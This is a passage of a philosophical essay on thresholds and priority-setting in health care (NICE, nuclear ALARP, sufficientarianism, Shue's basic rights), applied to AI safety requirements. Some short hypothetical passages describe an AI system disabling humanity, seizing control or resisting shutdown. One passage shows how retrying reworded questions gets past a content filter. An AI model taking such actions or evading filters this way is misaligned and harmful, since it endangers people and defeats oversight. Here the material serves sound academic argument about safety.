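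The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that anyone had found a principle of justice to support a universal right to a "decent minimum" of care, but he thought the law should guarantee the minimum anyway, for several reasons taken together. Some groups have special claims, such as soldiers wounded in war. Some care protects other people, for instance by stopping infections from spreading. Buchanan also argued that the state may enforce beneficence, which means making people contribute to the care of those in need. He argued that even generous people may hold back if they aren't sure others will give enough to build a hospital, or may scatter their gifts among too many causes, and that a compulsory scheme would solve both problems. Hanisch, in *Universal Health Care and Enforced Beneficence*, questions this last argument because Buchanan assumes that everyone is already beneficent, which makes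 it unclear why they need to be forced.

Buchanan's reasons support having a minimum but do much less to show what belongs in it. None of them favours simple or cheap care as such, and a wounded soldier may have a claim to long and expensive surgery. The strength of a claim also depends on the reason behind it. In *Just health care*, the philosopher Leonard Fleck argues that an obligation based on beneficence is much weaker than one based on justice. Tristram Engelhardt, in *Rights to health care*, denies that there is a basic human right even to a decent minimum, because such a right would be a claim on other people's services or goods and could conflict with their freedom. He accepts that people can acquire rights to care through special agreements. If Engelhardt is correct, calling a treatment basic doesn't give anyone a right to it, let alone one that takes priority over other people's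 rights.

Fleck also thinks that "basic", "essential", "adequate" and "medically necessary" are too vague to determine which services a country should guarantee. In his view, the answer depends on what a treatment costs, how well it works and the condition of the patient who needs it, and citizens have to work out which claims and limits are just through fair democratic deliberation. He agrees with Veatch that the label doesn't settle the question, but proposes a procedure instead of Veatch's principle.

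The proposal is attractive because reasonable people disagree about the kidney case and somebody has to decide. But a fair vote can give the answer authority without making it correct, and the citizens will need reasons to offer one another. If one of them says that dental care should come first because it is basic, the others will have to ask what that means and why it matters, and they will have to consider the bridging premise again.

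### "Ordinary" and "extraordinary" treatment

Catholic theologians had a similar dispute long before Oregon drew up its list. In the sixteenth century, Francisco de Vitoria asked how much a person must do to stay alive. According to *Has the sanctity of life law ‘gone too far’?*, he held that people must normally use ordinary means, such as those that are easily available and in common use, but not extraordinary ones. He seems to link common use to moral obligation, but he did not think common use was enough, since he also said that people could refuse ordinary means that would burden them excessively.

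Later theologians developed the exceptions, as Wildes (1996) explains in *Ordinary and Extraordinary Means and the Quality of Life*. A treatment could be extraordinary because of its pain, difficulty or expense, or because the patient felt a strong horror of it. Theologians usually judged these burdens relative to the individual, so an operation that a rich patient ought to accept could be optional for a poor one. Cardinal Juan de Lugo, who died in 1660, imagined a man condemned to death by fire who has enough water to put out some of the flames but not all. Although water is common, simple and cheap, de Lugo thought that the man had no duty to use it, because it would only delay his death.

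Wildes therefore thinks the distinction is misnamed. It depends on how a treatment affects the lives of the patient and others, not on the kind of treatment. He still gives common use a limited role, since a treatment must be part of normal care before anyone has a duty to accept it, but being part of normal care doesn't create the duty.

The name still misled people. A Florida judge allowed a man dying of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, to have his respirator withdrawn at his request. His doctor later called the respirator standard procedure, since he dealt with such machines every day. The judge said that making a hole in a man's windpipe and inserting a machine was certainly extraordinary. The doctor meant that respirators are common, and the judge apparently meant that they are drastic. Neither remark shows whether this man had good reason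 to refuse the machine.

The confusion has also affected the debate about feeding tubes for patients who are permanently unconscious. In *Proportionate and Disproportionate Treatment*, Shannon reviews the Catholic side of this debate and distinguishes the medical use of "ordinary" from the moral one. One of the publications that prompted the article, from 2008, had "Basic Care" in its title. "Basic" may mean only that nurses provide tube feeding routinely, but that doesn't settle whether a family must accept it. If the word means that nobody may withhold tube feeding, using it assumes what is in dispute.

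Meyers (1984), in *Intended goals and appropriate treatment*, argues that the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary treatment has little or no moral value unless one gives the preservation of life a nearly absolute status. Without that assumption, people should decide by working out the medical and moral duties in the case. The assumption plausibly matters because anyone who thinks life must almost always be preserved needs a way to mark the few exceptions, and the term "extraordinary" does this. The term is unnecessary for people who already weigh a longer life against pain and the patient's wishes.

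O'Neil (1978), in *In Defense of the "Ordinary" / "Extraordinary" Distinction*, defended the traditional doctrine against Veatch, who had suggested in a 1976 book asking which treatments it is reasonable to refuse, mainly from the patient's own point of view. O'Neil replied that the tradition already had a better test of reasonableness. Pope Pius XII had said in 1957 that ordinary means are those that impose no grave burden on oneself or another. As O'Neil interprets the doctrine, a reasonable person may decline a treatment that is useless or that significantly burdens the patient or others.

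The words "or others" matter to O'Neil. He imagines a patient who demands the only place in an intensive care unit when other patients are more likely to benefit from it. He argues that Veatch's proposal would oblige the doctor to agree, while the traditional doctrine would not. O'Neil also separates what a patient ought to do from what a patient has a right to do. For example, a Christian Scientist may have the right to refuse a blood transfusion and still be wrong to do so.

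On this reading the distinction was always moral, and anyone who infers a duty from the fact that a treatment is common has misunderstood it. O'Neil's defence is convincing as an account of what the doctrine meant, but it doesn't justify the doctrine's terms, and O'Neil conceded that "required" and "expendable" might be better. Much of Meyers's criticism also still applies. If doctors can call a treatment ordinary only after they have judged that it is useful and not too burdensome, calling it ordinary restates that judgement without adding a reason for it.

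*Ordinary, extraordinary and neutral medical treatment* accepts part of both positions. It argues that "ordinary" and "extraordinary" can be meaningful terms, but only in a clinical context, because which one applies to a procedure depends on the patient's circumstances. It also argues that some procedures are neither.

Some recent Catholic definitions of ordinary treatment combine practical and moral conditions. *Catholic Perspective on Decision-Making for Critically Ill Newborns and Infants* counts a treatment as ordinary if it is part of the available standard of care, doesn't cost the person too much, isn't physiologically futile and has proportionate burdens. Since a treatment must meet every condition, a common and cheap one can still fail to be ordinary, as de Lugo's water would. The definition works less well for treatments that aren't yet standard. Suppose a hospital has a safe and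 effective antidote to a rare poison, but it isn't yet part of standard care. It would fail the first condition, although a parent who refused it for a dying child would need a very good excuse.

This solution doesn't fully work for basic care. A doctor can judge whether a treatment is ordinary by considering what it would do for one patient. A state that guarantees basic care has to compare many people's claims, most of them before anyone has fallen ill, and list the covered treatments in advance.

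## Why a threshold is not yet a moral floor

A government that guarantees basic care must decide where the guarantee stops, and a safety regulator must decide how much protection is enough to comply. Both need a threshold, a point on a scale where a rule's requirements change. Suppose an AI regulator tests every developer's filter with 200 dangerous questions and requires it to block at least 95% of them. Many people would conclude that a developer whose filter scores below 95% does wrong, and that doing better than 95% is optional.

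This reasoning, which can be called the threshold inference, is a fallacy because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. The rule determines what developers must do to comply with it. It would also determine what they ought to do if 95% were a moral floor, meaning a level below which it is wrong to fall for reasons that don't depend on where a rule draws its line. But the existence of the rule can't show that 95% is such a floor.

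A developer who breaks a fair law usually does something wrong, because its competitors have paid to comply and the public has relied on the rule. But whether this reason applies depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. If the regulator lowered the requirement to 90%, a developer at 92% would no longer be breaking the law, but the same 16 questions would still get past its filter.

The threshold inference can involve three separate errors. One is to assume that a line rests on moral reasons when somebody set it because of budgets or measurement. The regulator may have chosen 95% because small companies could afford it, or because a 200-question test can't reliably tell a 97% filter from a 98% one. Oregon's funding line depended on the year's budget, and lawmakers may base an AI rule on computing power because it is easier to measure than danger.

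Meeting a threshold also doesn't prove that a developer has done enough. If a filter blocks 96% of 200 questions and an afternoon's work would raise this to 99%, that work would cut the number that get through from eight to two. It would be strange to skip it just because the filter had already met the threshold.

People also wrongly treat a tiny shortfall as different in kind from a tiny surplus. A filter that blocks 189 questions and lets through eleven fails the test, while one that blocks 191 and lets through nine passes. The regulator may have to treat them differently because a rule needs a definite line, but the users of the two models face almost the same danger.

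### The price of a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) on which new medicines to buy. It judges each medicine by how much more it costs than current care for each quality-adjusted year of life it adds. Since April 2026 the standard threshold has been a range of £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. A medicine that costs £64,000 more than current care and adds two quality-adjusted years comes to £32,000 per quality-adjusted year, which is above the old range but inside the new one.

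NICE officially justifies its threshold by opportunity cost, meaning the health that other patients lose when the NHS takes money from their care to pay for a new medicine. This would give the threshold some moral content, because it would separate medicines that bring more health than they displace from those that bring less. But according to Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, the original threshold range came from deliberation and judgement, because no measurements of what the NHS gives up existed when NICE began.

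Economists have since estimated that existing NHS services produce an extra quality-adjusted year of life for about £13,000. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* expresses the same estimate as 773 years for every £10 million. Spending £10 million on a medicine that costs £30,000 per quality-adjusted year gains about 333 years. If the estimate is right and the money comes from average services, patients as a whole have a net loss of about 440 years, or about 487 if the medicine costs £35,000 per quality-adjusted year.

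The state values a quality-adjusted year of health at £15,000 in the health department's impact assessments and at roughly twice that when it buys new drugs.

Even a perfectly measured threshold would only be a break-even point. Spending £10 million on a medicine costing £13,100 per year gained would bring 763 years, ten fewer than the spending displaced. At £12,900, it would bring two more than were displaced. Near the threshold, the decision hardly affects how much health the NHS produces. The large losses come from medicines far above it, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish them from medicines just above it.

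### Why the range moved

The government announced the increase in December 2025 as part of a trade deal that would exempt British medicines and medical devices from US tariffs for three years. No government had changed the standard range since NICE was founded 26 years earlier. NICE (2025) described the change as a way to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies, and expected it to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 it already recommended. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues point out that ministers offered no evidence that the NHS's opportunity cost had risen. They attribute the change to US government pressure and drug companies' warnings that they would invest elsewhere.

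NICE's defence was that in a tax-funded service the government should decide how much to spend on health. That is a good reason for the government to choose the figure, but it doesn't give patients whose medicine costs £34,000 per healthy year a stronger claim to treatment than they had in 2025.

Supporters of a higher range also argued that it should rise with inflation. This would be reasonable if the range were a price the public had agreed to pay. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that a threshold based on opportunity cost measures how much health the NHS produces with its last pound. They argue that general inflation is a poor guide to this because the services that lose funding, and the patients who need them, change over time. They add that updating the old range makes little sense if it was already too high.

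The likely effect on patients is disputed. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, estimate that the deal will cause about 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. Their figure covers the whole deal, including a commitment to double the share of national income spent on new medicines, so it can't be attributed to the threshold alone. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the estimate relies on a contested figure for opportunity cost, leaves out the deal's benefits and assumes that Britain could have kept its old arrangements. These are fair reasons to doubt the total, but the patients who lose care still need to be counted. The drug industry's headline figure leaves them out, because its trade body counted only the people who stand to gain, as Marshall (2026) reports in *15,000 patients per year could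 benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*.

The change does not apply to past decisions. Suppose NICE rejected a medicine in 2024 because it cost £33,000 per healthy year. The company can ask for a new appraisal if it has a good reason, such as significant new evidence, but NICE won't routinely reopen the case. Meanwhile, patients with a different disease could get a new medicine with the same cost per healthy year. The time it takes to reappraise old medicines may be a sound administrative reason for this, but neither group of patients is sicker or more deserving.

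NICE's system is better than a single cut-off in one respect. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* (an ICER is the extra cost per extra healthy year) notes that NICE's committees have discretion both within the range and beyond it, so a medicine that is £100 over the upper limit doesn't have to be rejected for that reason.

### A higher price for cancer drugs

Some people want the NHS and other health systems to pay more for a year of life when the disease is cancer. *Reassessing onco-exceptionalism* (Frühwein, Münch and Paul, 2025) reviews this idea for new immune therapies. Its supporters appeal to the severity of advanced cancer, the rule of rescue and fairness towards patients who have few other options. Surveys consistently find that the public wants to give priority to severe illness, even when the treatment is less effective than the alternatives. But people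 asked to make explicit trade-offs give more weight to a patient's overall health than to the severity of a particular condition.

Frühwein and colleagues doubt that cancer deserves special treatment, because the severity of a disease does not show whether a drug for it works. They argue that a severity premium could fund a nearly useless drug for a grave disease while patients with milder conditions go without cheap and effective care. High prices are also a poor sign of benefit. A study they cite compared 65 cancer drugs in the United States and four European countries and found no significant correlation between monthly cost and clinical benefit among the drugs for solid tumours.

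The appeal to severity is a real moral argument, unlike the appeal to tariffs, but it doesn't support a threshold for cancer. Surgeons can remove many early skin cancers in a single visit, while advanced heart failure can kill within months. If severity justifies a higher price, the NHS should pay it for the heart patient and not for the skin cancer patient. England has already moved in this direction. In 2022, after a long review and public consultation, NICE replaced its policy of accepting higher prices for end-of-life treatments, many of them cancer drugs, with an adjustment for severity.

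Severity also comes in degrees, so it is a reason to pay more as illness gets worse, but we can't tell from severity alone where the price should jump. And if the NHS announces that it will pay twice as much for a healthy year in one group of patients, companies can charge up to the new limit for drugs they would have sold for less, and those patients gain nothing.

### Britain's basic safety levels

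British nuclear regulators set thresholds, but an operator's duty does not end when it meets them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has nine numerical targets for risk and radiation exposure, each with a "basic safety level" and a stricter "basic safety objective". For employees who work with radiation, ONR sets the level at 20 millisieverts a year, which is also the legal limit, and the objective at 1. For accidents, the level is a one in 10,000 chance per year that a given person will die.

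Since 1974, operators have had a separate legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They must adopt any further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (as low as reasonably practicable), makes clear that a plant can meet the basic safety levels and still fail in this duty.

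An example with two invented plants shows how the threshold inference can lead to wrong judgments about operators. At the first plant, the most exposed person has a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. This meets the basic safety level, but the operator is breaking the law by leaving out a cheap valve that would halve the risk. At the second, the chance is 1.1 in 10,000, which exceeds the level and will get close attention from inspectors, but the operator has done its legal duty by taking every reasonably practicable measure.

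No court has said exactly how far a measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of Britain's safety regulator, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. To prevent harm worth £100,000, an operator would then have to spend up to about £200,000 when the risk is low and up to about £1 million when it is higher. The duty therefore gets more demanding as the risk grows, instead of starting or stopping at a threshold. ONR also ignores whether an operator can afford a measure, so a poor company can't claim a lower standard.

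ONR doesn't require best practice, only practice good enough to bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and operators who follow established standards will usually have done enough. But an improvement is optional only if it would cost far too much for what it achieves, and someone has to show this for each improvement.

ONR has become more open about the purpose of its lower line. Under the current guide, inspectors don't usually ask for more once the risk is below the basic safety objective, although the operator's duty is unchanged. The draft new edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) renames this line the "regulatory focus level". According to the draft, further scrutiny below this level would be a poor use of ONR's resources, and nobody should view the line as a target. The old word "objective" suggested that an operator who reached it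 had finished. An earlier edition had already changed the upper line from a basic safety "limit" to a "level" because operators could exceed it if they had an extremely strong case, as the consultancy Risktec explains in *The new safety assessment principles*.

The upper line is more plausibly a moral floor than a line set by a budget. It comes from a judgement that some risks are too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing. However, that judgement is mainly evidence of what people put up with, and some may accept a dangerous job because they can't find a safer one.

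The British approach also has drawbacks. An operator can't be certain it has done enough unless a court decides, while a company that only has to meet a number can check by measuring. Inspectors rarely pursue small risks, so an operator that stops working on safety when it reaches the lower line may never hear a complaint. The threshold inference is contrary to the law, but the way ONR uses its limited staff could still encourage it.

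### The moral importance of having enough

Some philosophers think certain thresholds matter morally. Sufficientarians hold that justice is chiefly about making sure everyone has enough. Parker (2026), in *Reconciling Subsistence Emissions and Prevention in Environmentally Sustainable Healthcare*, divides this view into several claims. All sufficientarians accept the positive thesis, that it is especially important for people to have enough. Some, including Harry Frankfurt, add the negative thesis, that once people have enough, it doesn't matter for justice how much more some have than others. Others prefer a weaker "shift thesis", that the reasons for helping people change once they have enough but don't disappear.

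The philosopher Henry Shue describes such a threshold as "the line beneath which no one is to be allowed to sink". Oregon's commission described basic care in almost the same words, but Shue starts from what people need for a decent life rather than a cost formula.

The charge of arbitrariness applies to every version of the theory. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility*, acknowledge that two people in very similar health can have very different claims because one is just above the threshold and the other just below. One reply, which they draw from the philosopher Liam Shields, is that a small difference in ability can make a large moral difference. For example, one person may be able to form and pursue a plan for life, though with great difficulty, while someone with slightly less ability can't do it at all.

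This reply works when something important changes at the threshold, as when a rope is half a metre too short to reach someone in a well. Pain and mobility seldom have a point where that happens. Sufficientarians also disagree about where "enough" lies. Their proposals include survival, basic human functioning and a minimally decent life.

Defenders of a threshold can answer that a blurred boundary may still separate things that differ greatly. Day becomes night at no exact second, yet people can tell noon from midnight. This seems right, but it supports a zone rather than a sharp line. Agony is clearly below the zone and an occasional headache is clearly above it. In between, people with slightly different levels of pain have slightly different claims. An official who needs a definite cut-off has to choose a point inside the zone, and that choice will depend on convenience even if the zone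 has a moral basis.

Sufficientarians who care only about how many people reach the threshold make the problem worse. Davies and Savulescu imagine a threshold that requires freedom from all but minor pain, and a choice between two patients. A painkiller could remove Abby's moderate pain completely or reduce Bridget's severe pain to a moderate level. Only treating Abby puts another person above the threshold, so these sufficientarians will treat her. Those who give more weight to worse conditions may treat Bridget, which seems more humane. Hospital managers who care only about meeting a target face the same temptation to help the patients closest to it and neglect those furthest away.

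The negative thesis has its own difficulties. Suppose everyone in a town is healthy enough, but one resident has an aching knee and another is in perfect health. The clinic can treat the knee or give the second resident a massage. If justice requires nothing more once both are healthy enough, the clinic treats nobody unjustly by choosing the massage. Healthcare emissions, Parker's subject, provide a harder case. On the view he describes, hospitals may emit greenhouse gases when they have no cleaner way to make patients healthy enough, but emissions for any benefit above that threshold are unjustified. Taken literally, this would rule out even tiny emissions that relieved moderate back pain for thousands of people, if people with such pain count as healthy enough.

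A defender of the negative thesis could reply that it concerns only justice, so kindness may still be a reason to treat the knee. This fits the common-sense view that a clinic should treat it, but is less help to a government, which has to decide whether patients with moderate pain have any claim on public money. Parker replies instead that people need to have enough securely. A vaccine for a healthy person can then count as part of the minimum, because without it she might fall below the threshold. This supports prevention, but gives no reason to treat the knee unless it is likely to get much worse.

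Another option is to set the threshold so high that little above it matters. Frankfurt suggests that people have enough when they are content with what they have. But some people won't be content without minor cosmetic surgery, and a public health service can reasonably refuse to pay for that. Davies and Savulescu instead combine low thresholds, such as freedom from severe pain, with strong but not absolute priority for people below them. This fits the shift thesis and is the most plausible of these positions, because people above a low line still have some claim to help. It also gives up the idea that rising above the line is morally optional.

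Parker (2025), in *Sufficiency and healthcare emissions*, argues that we can't tell whether 5 or 25 megatonnes of carbon dioxide is enough for a health system until we ask what it should be enough for. A regulator who requires a filter to block 95% of dangerous questions must likewise ask what that threshold is meant to achieve. If the aim is to discourage casual misuse, 95% may be plenty. If it is to stop a determined person from getting instructions for a weapon, and each new wording has a one in twenty chance of getting through, then someone who tries twenty wordings has about a 64% chance of success. A filter that blocks 96% would reduce this only to about 56%.

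## What can justify putting some requirements first

A health ministry can justify paying for vaccines before cosmetic surgery by pointing out that children who miss their vaccines may die, without calling either one basic. Putting a basic tier of requirements first needs a similar reason, because neither a practical criterion nor a threshold provides one. Five candidates appear in writing on health care, human rights and AI: the requirement prevents severe harm, other requirements depend on it, the harm it prevents can't be undone, it is easy to meet, and people who otherwise disagree agree on it.

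### Severity and the worst off

No country can pay for every treatment its people need. Norheim (2016), in *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage*, argues that governments should therefore meet needs in a fair order, and names three criteria that ethicists widely accept: cost-effectiveness, priority to the worse off (the sickest or the poorest), and protection against medical bills that ruin families.

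These criteria can conflict. Suppose a skin cream adds more healthy life per dollar than dialysis, but a family that has to buy dialysis privately must sell its farm. Norheim would give dialysis extra weight both because the patient is very ill and because public coverage would save the farm. Whether that moves dialysis ahead of the cream depends on the numbers. Norheim gives no separate weight to how many people have a condition, so a rare disease can rank as high as a common one.

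*The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* argues that severity should count because the worse off have priority, not because of equality. In its example, Derek is ill while everyone around him is healthy. If all the others become as ill as Derek, the inequality disappears. On an account based on equality, his illness would then be less severe, although his health has not changed. Priority for the worse off avoids this result because it depends only on how ill Derek is.

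On this view, the same improvement matters more the lower a person starts. The paper doesn't specify how much more, and that can decide who gets treated. On a 100-point health scale, suppose one treatment raises a patient from 10 to 30 and another raises a different patient from 60 to 90. If points gained by the sicker patient count double, the treatments are worth 40 and 30, and the sicker patient comes first. If they count for only a fifth more, the treatments are worth 24 and 30, and the healthier patient comes first.

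Treatments for the most severe needs are often neither simple nor cheap. De Campos-Rudinsky (2021), in *Post-COVID-19 WHO Reform*, compares a patient with Ebola who urgently needs the experimental drug ZMapp with a depressed 16-year-old who wants cosmetic nose surgery. She counts only the Ebola patient's need as basic, because it is a matter of survival. Yet surgeons were reshaping noses long before anyone developed ZMapp, so a basic tier drawn from common practice might well include the surgery and leave out the drug.

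Norheim observes that the most cost-effective services often help the worse off, but not always, so a planner who chooses services for their cost-effectiveness will sometimes miss the sickest people.

A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicidal thoughts does far more harm to that teenager than a chatbot that swears does to any adult. A developer that cared about severity would put its effort into recognising the teenager's state over weeks of conversation, which is much harder than blocking swear words.

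The main objection is that priority for the worse off reduces the total gain in health. In the example, putting the sicker patient first produces a gain of 20 points instead of 30. *The Ethical Basis of Severity* accepts this loss. It holds that an improvement carries less moral weight the healthier a person already is, so the larger total gain isn't always the better outcome. This seems right for moderate losses. Priority for the worse off doesn't require doctors to spend a fortune to bring a dying patient almost no benefit, which would be much less convincing. The extra weight attaches to an improvement, so a treatment that improves nothing gets no weight, however ill the patient is. Norheim similarly says that a heart transplant would be wasted on someone likely to die of cancer a month later.

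Comparing severity also doesn't always show which requirement should come first. De Campos-Rudinsky compares the Ebola patient with a 33-year-old who urgently needs treatment for colon cancer. Both needs are basic on her account. The World Health Organization has reason to put the Ebola patient first because Ebola can spread across borders and the organisation's job is to coordinate countries' responses to such threats. A hospital has a different job and could reasonably treat the cancer patient first. So when two requirements prevent equally severe harm, an organisation's role may determine which one it should put first. For example, only the developer can protect a model's weights inside its own data centres, while governments are better placed to stockpile vaccines against an engineered virus.

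### Requirements that others depend on

Shue (1980) argued in *Basic Rights* that the human rights to honour first and sacrifice last are those that people need in order to enjoy any other right. One is security, which means protection from violence such as murder, torture and rape. Another is subsistence, which covers clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

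Workers have no real freedom to join a union if their employer can threaten to beat them for it and nobody will stop him, whatever the constitution says. Hunger gives employers a similar power. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, describes people who accept an unwanted marriage, or send their children to work instead of school, because they would otherwise starve. If a government bans child labour but does nothing about the hunger, the ban may leave the child worse off.

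Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, sets out Shue's reasoning as it might apply to someone who already believes in a right to vote. In simplified form it runs:

1. You accept the right to vote and want it to work in practice.
2. It can't work in practice unless people also have an effective right to subsistence.
3. Anyone who wants an end has a very strong reason to want whatever is necessary for it.
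4. So you have a very strong reason to support a right to subsistence.

Most disputes concern step 2. Nickel distinguishes support that a right needs from support that is merely useful. He thinks free speech needs fair trials, since a government could otherwise jail its critics at will. Free schooling helps people take part in politics, but they may be able to do so without it. Useful support still provides a reason, though a weaker one that must be weighed against others.

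One way to tell a precondition from a step that merely comes early is to imagine leaving it out. A company's safety tests will work just as well if it skips the press release announcing them, but the money it spent on filters may achieve little if it leaves its model's weights unprotected. A precondition can also come late. A kidney transplant, for example, fails unless the patient takes anti-rejection drugs for years afterwards.

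Preconditions can also be expensive or difficult to meet. Protecting model weights from a skilled thief is difficult, for example, and by early 2025 AI companies had made less progress on it than on any of their other voluntary commitments.

The more ambitious a goal is, the more it depends on its preconditions. Shue claimed only that people can't *fully* enjoy other rights without security and subsistence. Nickel points out that many people who accept a right would settle for an adequate version of it, given the cost of a perfect one, and an adequate version may need less support. Similarly, preventing the theft of model weights is necessary for some ambitious safety goals but not for some modest ones. If a foreign intelligence service has copied a model, the developer can still stop careless customers from getting dangerous answers, but can't keep the model's knowledge of weapons from that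 service.

Shue's argument also doesn't rank the basic rights against one another. According to a note in *Basic Rights*, each of them is necessary to all the others, so people enjoy either all of them or none. A poor country that can afford either more police or more food therefore can't use the argument to choose between them.

Thomas Pogge offered a counterexample to Shue's claim that nobody can enjoy any right without security and subsistence. Kidnappers beat and starve a man whose country firmly protects its citizens' nationality. He has neither security nor food, but nobody has taken his nationality, so he seems to enjoy at least one right. Yonehara replies that the man has a nationality without enjoying it as a right. For Shue, enjoying the right requires institutions that don't deprive people of their nationality, protect them from anyone who tries to, and help them if this protection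 fails. In a country that doesn't protect people from violence, the kidnappers could take the man's papers and sell him abroad. If his government then did nothing, he would be stateless in practice.

This reply is only partly convincing. A state could be very bad at catching kidnappers but still take care to replace passports and bring its citizens home, and their nationality would then be fairly secure. Shue's claim about *every* other right therefore looks too strong. The counterexample doesn't refute Nickel's more modest conclusion, which is only that there is a very strong reason to protect subsistence, one that even stronger reasons can override.

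A precondition can compete for resources with the thing it supports. Nickel's example is health care and education, which help each other but draw on the same public money. Likewise, a developer that spends its entire safety budget on guarding the model weights will have nothing left to build the filters that this security is meant to protect.

### Harm that nobody can undo

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers a conflict between two goals for advanced AI, safety and moral alignment. A system is safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. It is morally aligned if rules with a good claim to be called moral largely guide what it does. An abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can use may be safe without being moral. A system that always seeks the greatest total good might be moral by some standards and still kill people in experiments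 if it expected enough others to benefit.

Even rules that sound cautious could be dangerous. Many deontologists, who hold that right and wrong don't depend mainly on consequences, think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. A powerful system that applied this view strictly might conclude that creating people is wrong because every human life includes some suffering. It might then disable humanity before anyone could make it help create more people.

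D'Alessandro gives four reasons for putting safety first when the goals conflict:

1. People can usually relax a safety measure later, but nobody can reverse human extinction or remove a system that has seized permanent control. Since nobody can be certain that a system follows the right moral principles, people should at least wait until they have removed as much doubt as possible.
2. What is morally best may not be best overall. People may have good non-moral reasons for wanting humanity to survive, such as long-term plans that extinction would cut short.
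3. There may be no moral truths for a system to follow. People would still have prudential reasons to protect their future.
4. People may owe a special loyalty to humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that our part of the universe would be better without us, and he thought we would be right to resist them.

The appeals to plans and prudence are explicitly non-moral, so they may show that people should put safety first, but not that safety has *moral* priority. Loyalty to humanity is a moral reason, though critics could call it a prejudice in favour of one's own species. The argument from reversibility is the most useful for ranking safety requirements, because it applies even when nobody thinks that morality and human survival conflict. By this argument, a developer who doubts its own judgement should avoid mistakes it couldn't correct.

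A developer who follows this advice will give priority to being able to shut a system down and to safeguards that stop it from helping anyone engineer a pandemic. Rude answers can wait, because the developer can still fix them next week. The safeguards that come first on this view have to be in place early, since they are no use after a catastrophe, but they are needed early because of their importance rather than the other way round. Many of them are also hard to build. For instance, no one yet knows how to make sure that a very capable system will never resist being shut down.

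One objection is that safety measures can do irreversible harm too. If a rule delays a new cancer drug by a year, the deaths the drug would have prevented in that year can't be undone. D'Alessandro could reply that a society that loses those patients can still notice its mistake and change the rule, while extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. That is a good reply, but it depends on the scale of the harm as well as its permanence, and on the risk being large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. If only the expected deaths of people now alive count, a delay that causes 1,000 deaths would be justified to remove the larger risk but not the smaller one.

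D'Alessandro says that safety should prevail when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, but he doesn't claim that it always should. He leaves open whether people should build a system that would kill five humans while perfecting a technology of enormous benefit. His argument therefore supports giving priority to a fairly short list of safeguards. It gives much less support to other measures that a company labels "safety", such as a filter for insults.

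### Ease

A man who fails to save a drowning child when he only had to throw a rope has no excuse, but he would have a good one if he had to swim out through a storm. The child's death and the parents' loss are equally bad in both cases.

The same distinction applies to AI developers. If one developer forgets to switch on a free setting, another decides against a $5 million monitor, and each omission leads to ten poisonings, the first developer deserves more blame. But a regulator who could prevent only one of the two disasters would have no reason to favor the first developer's victims.

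Ease also affects what to do first when there is time to do everything. Suppose one engineer has to install two safeguards, one that takes a day and one that takes 30 days, and going without either causes one unit of harm per day. If the engineer starts with the quick one, it is missing for one day and the slow one for 31, which adds up to 32 units of harm. Starting with the slow one results in 61. The engineer should do the quick job first even though it is no more important.

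In this example, the slow job should go first if it prevents more than 30 times as much harm per day as the quick one. If it prevents 40 units a day, for instance, 1,241 units of harm occur when the engineer starts with the quick job and 1,231 when the engineer starts with the slow one. If the engineer has time for only one of the two jobs, order no longer matters. Choosing a job that takes less time or money then helps only because the developer can use the savings for something else.

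There is therefore good reason to take cheap measures early, but they don't have moral priority in the sense of coming first when people must choose between them and other measures. A defender of cheap baselines might reply that failing to take an easy precaution is worse than failing to take a hard one, and that a developer should avoid the worse wrong. But how bad a failure would look is different from what the developer has most reason to prevent. If it can have either the free setting or a monitor that would save many more lives, but not both, it doesn't act well by choosing the setting to keep its record clean.

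Developers are also partly responsible for how hard a requirement is to meet. A company that never pays for research into monitoring will always find monitoring hard, and it can't use that as an excuse forever. British nuclear regulators similarly ignore whether an operator can afford a precaution.

Some researchers make a more ambitious appeal to ease, proposing to make AI safe before trying to align it fully with human values, partly because safety may need much less moral theory. This proposal rests on what David Dalrymple (davidad) calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable conditions that a system can meet and that together make humanity's survival very likely. Each condition gets a score of zero when a plan fully satisfies it and a negative score when the plan violates it. If every score stays close to zero, the plan is probably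 safe, although it may not do anything especially good.

Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing. An engineer can keep the sound below 80 decibels without knowing anything about music. For AI, he hopes to define the conditions in terms of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. A system that respected these boundaries wouldn't shoot or infect anyone. It also wouldn't cure cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary, but the conditions aren't meant to achieve that much.

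The proposal to put safety before alignment is attractive because people could rule out disasters without first agreeing on what makes life good. But ease alone doesn't justify that order, since a system that only plays chess would also be easy to make. The proposal also depends on the claim that preventing catastrophe is most urgent, which is close to D'Alessandro's argument.

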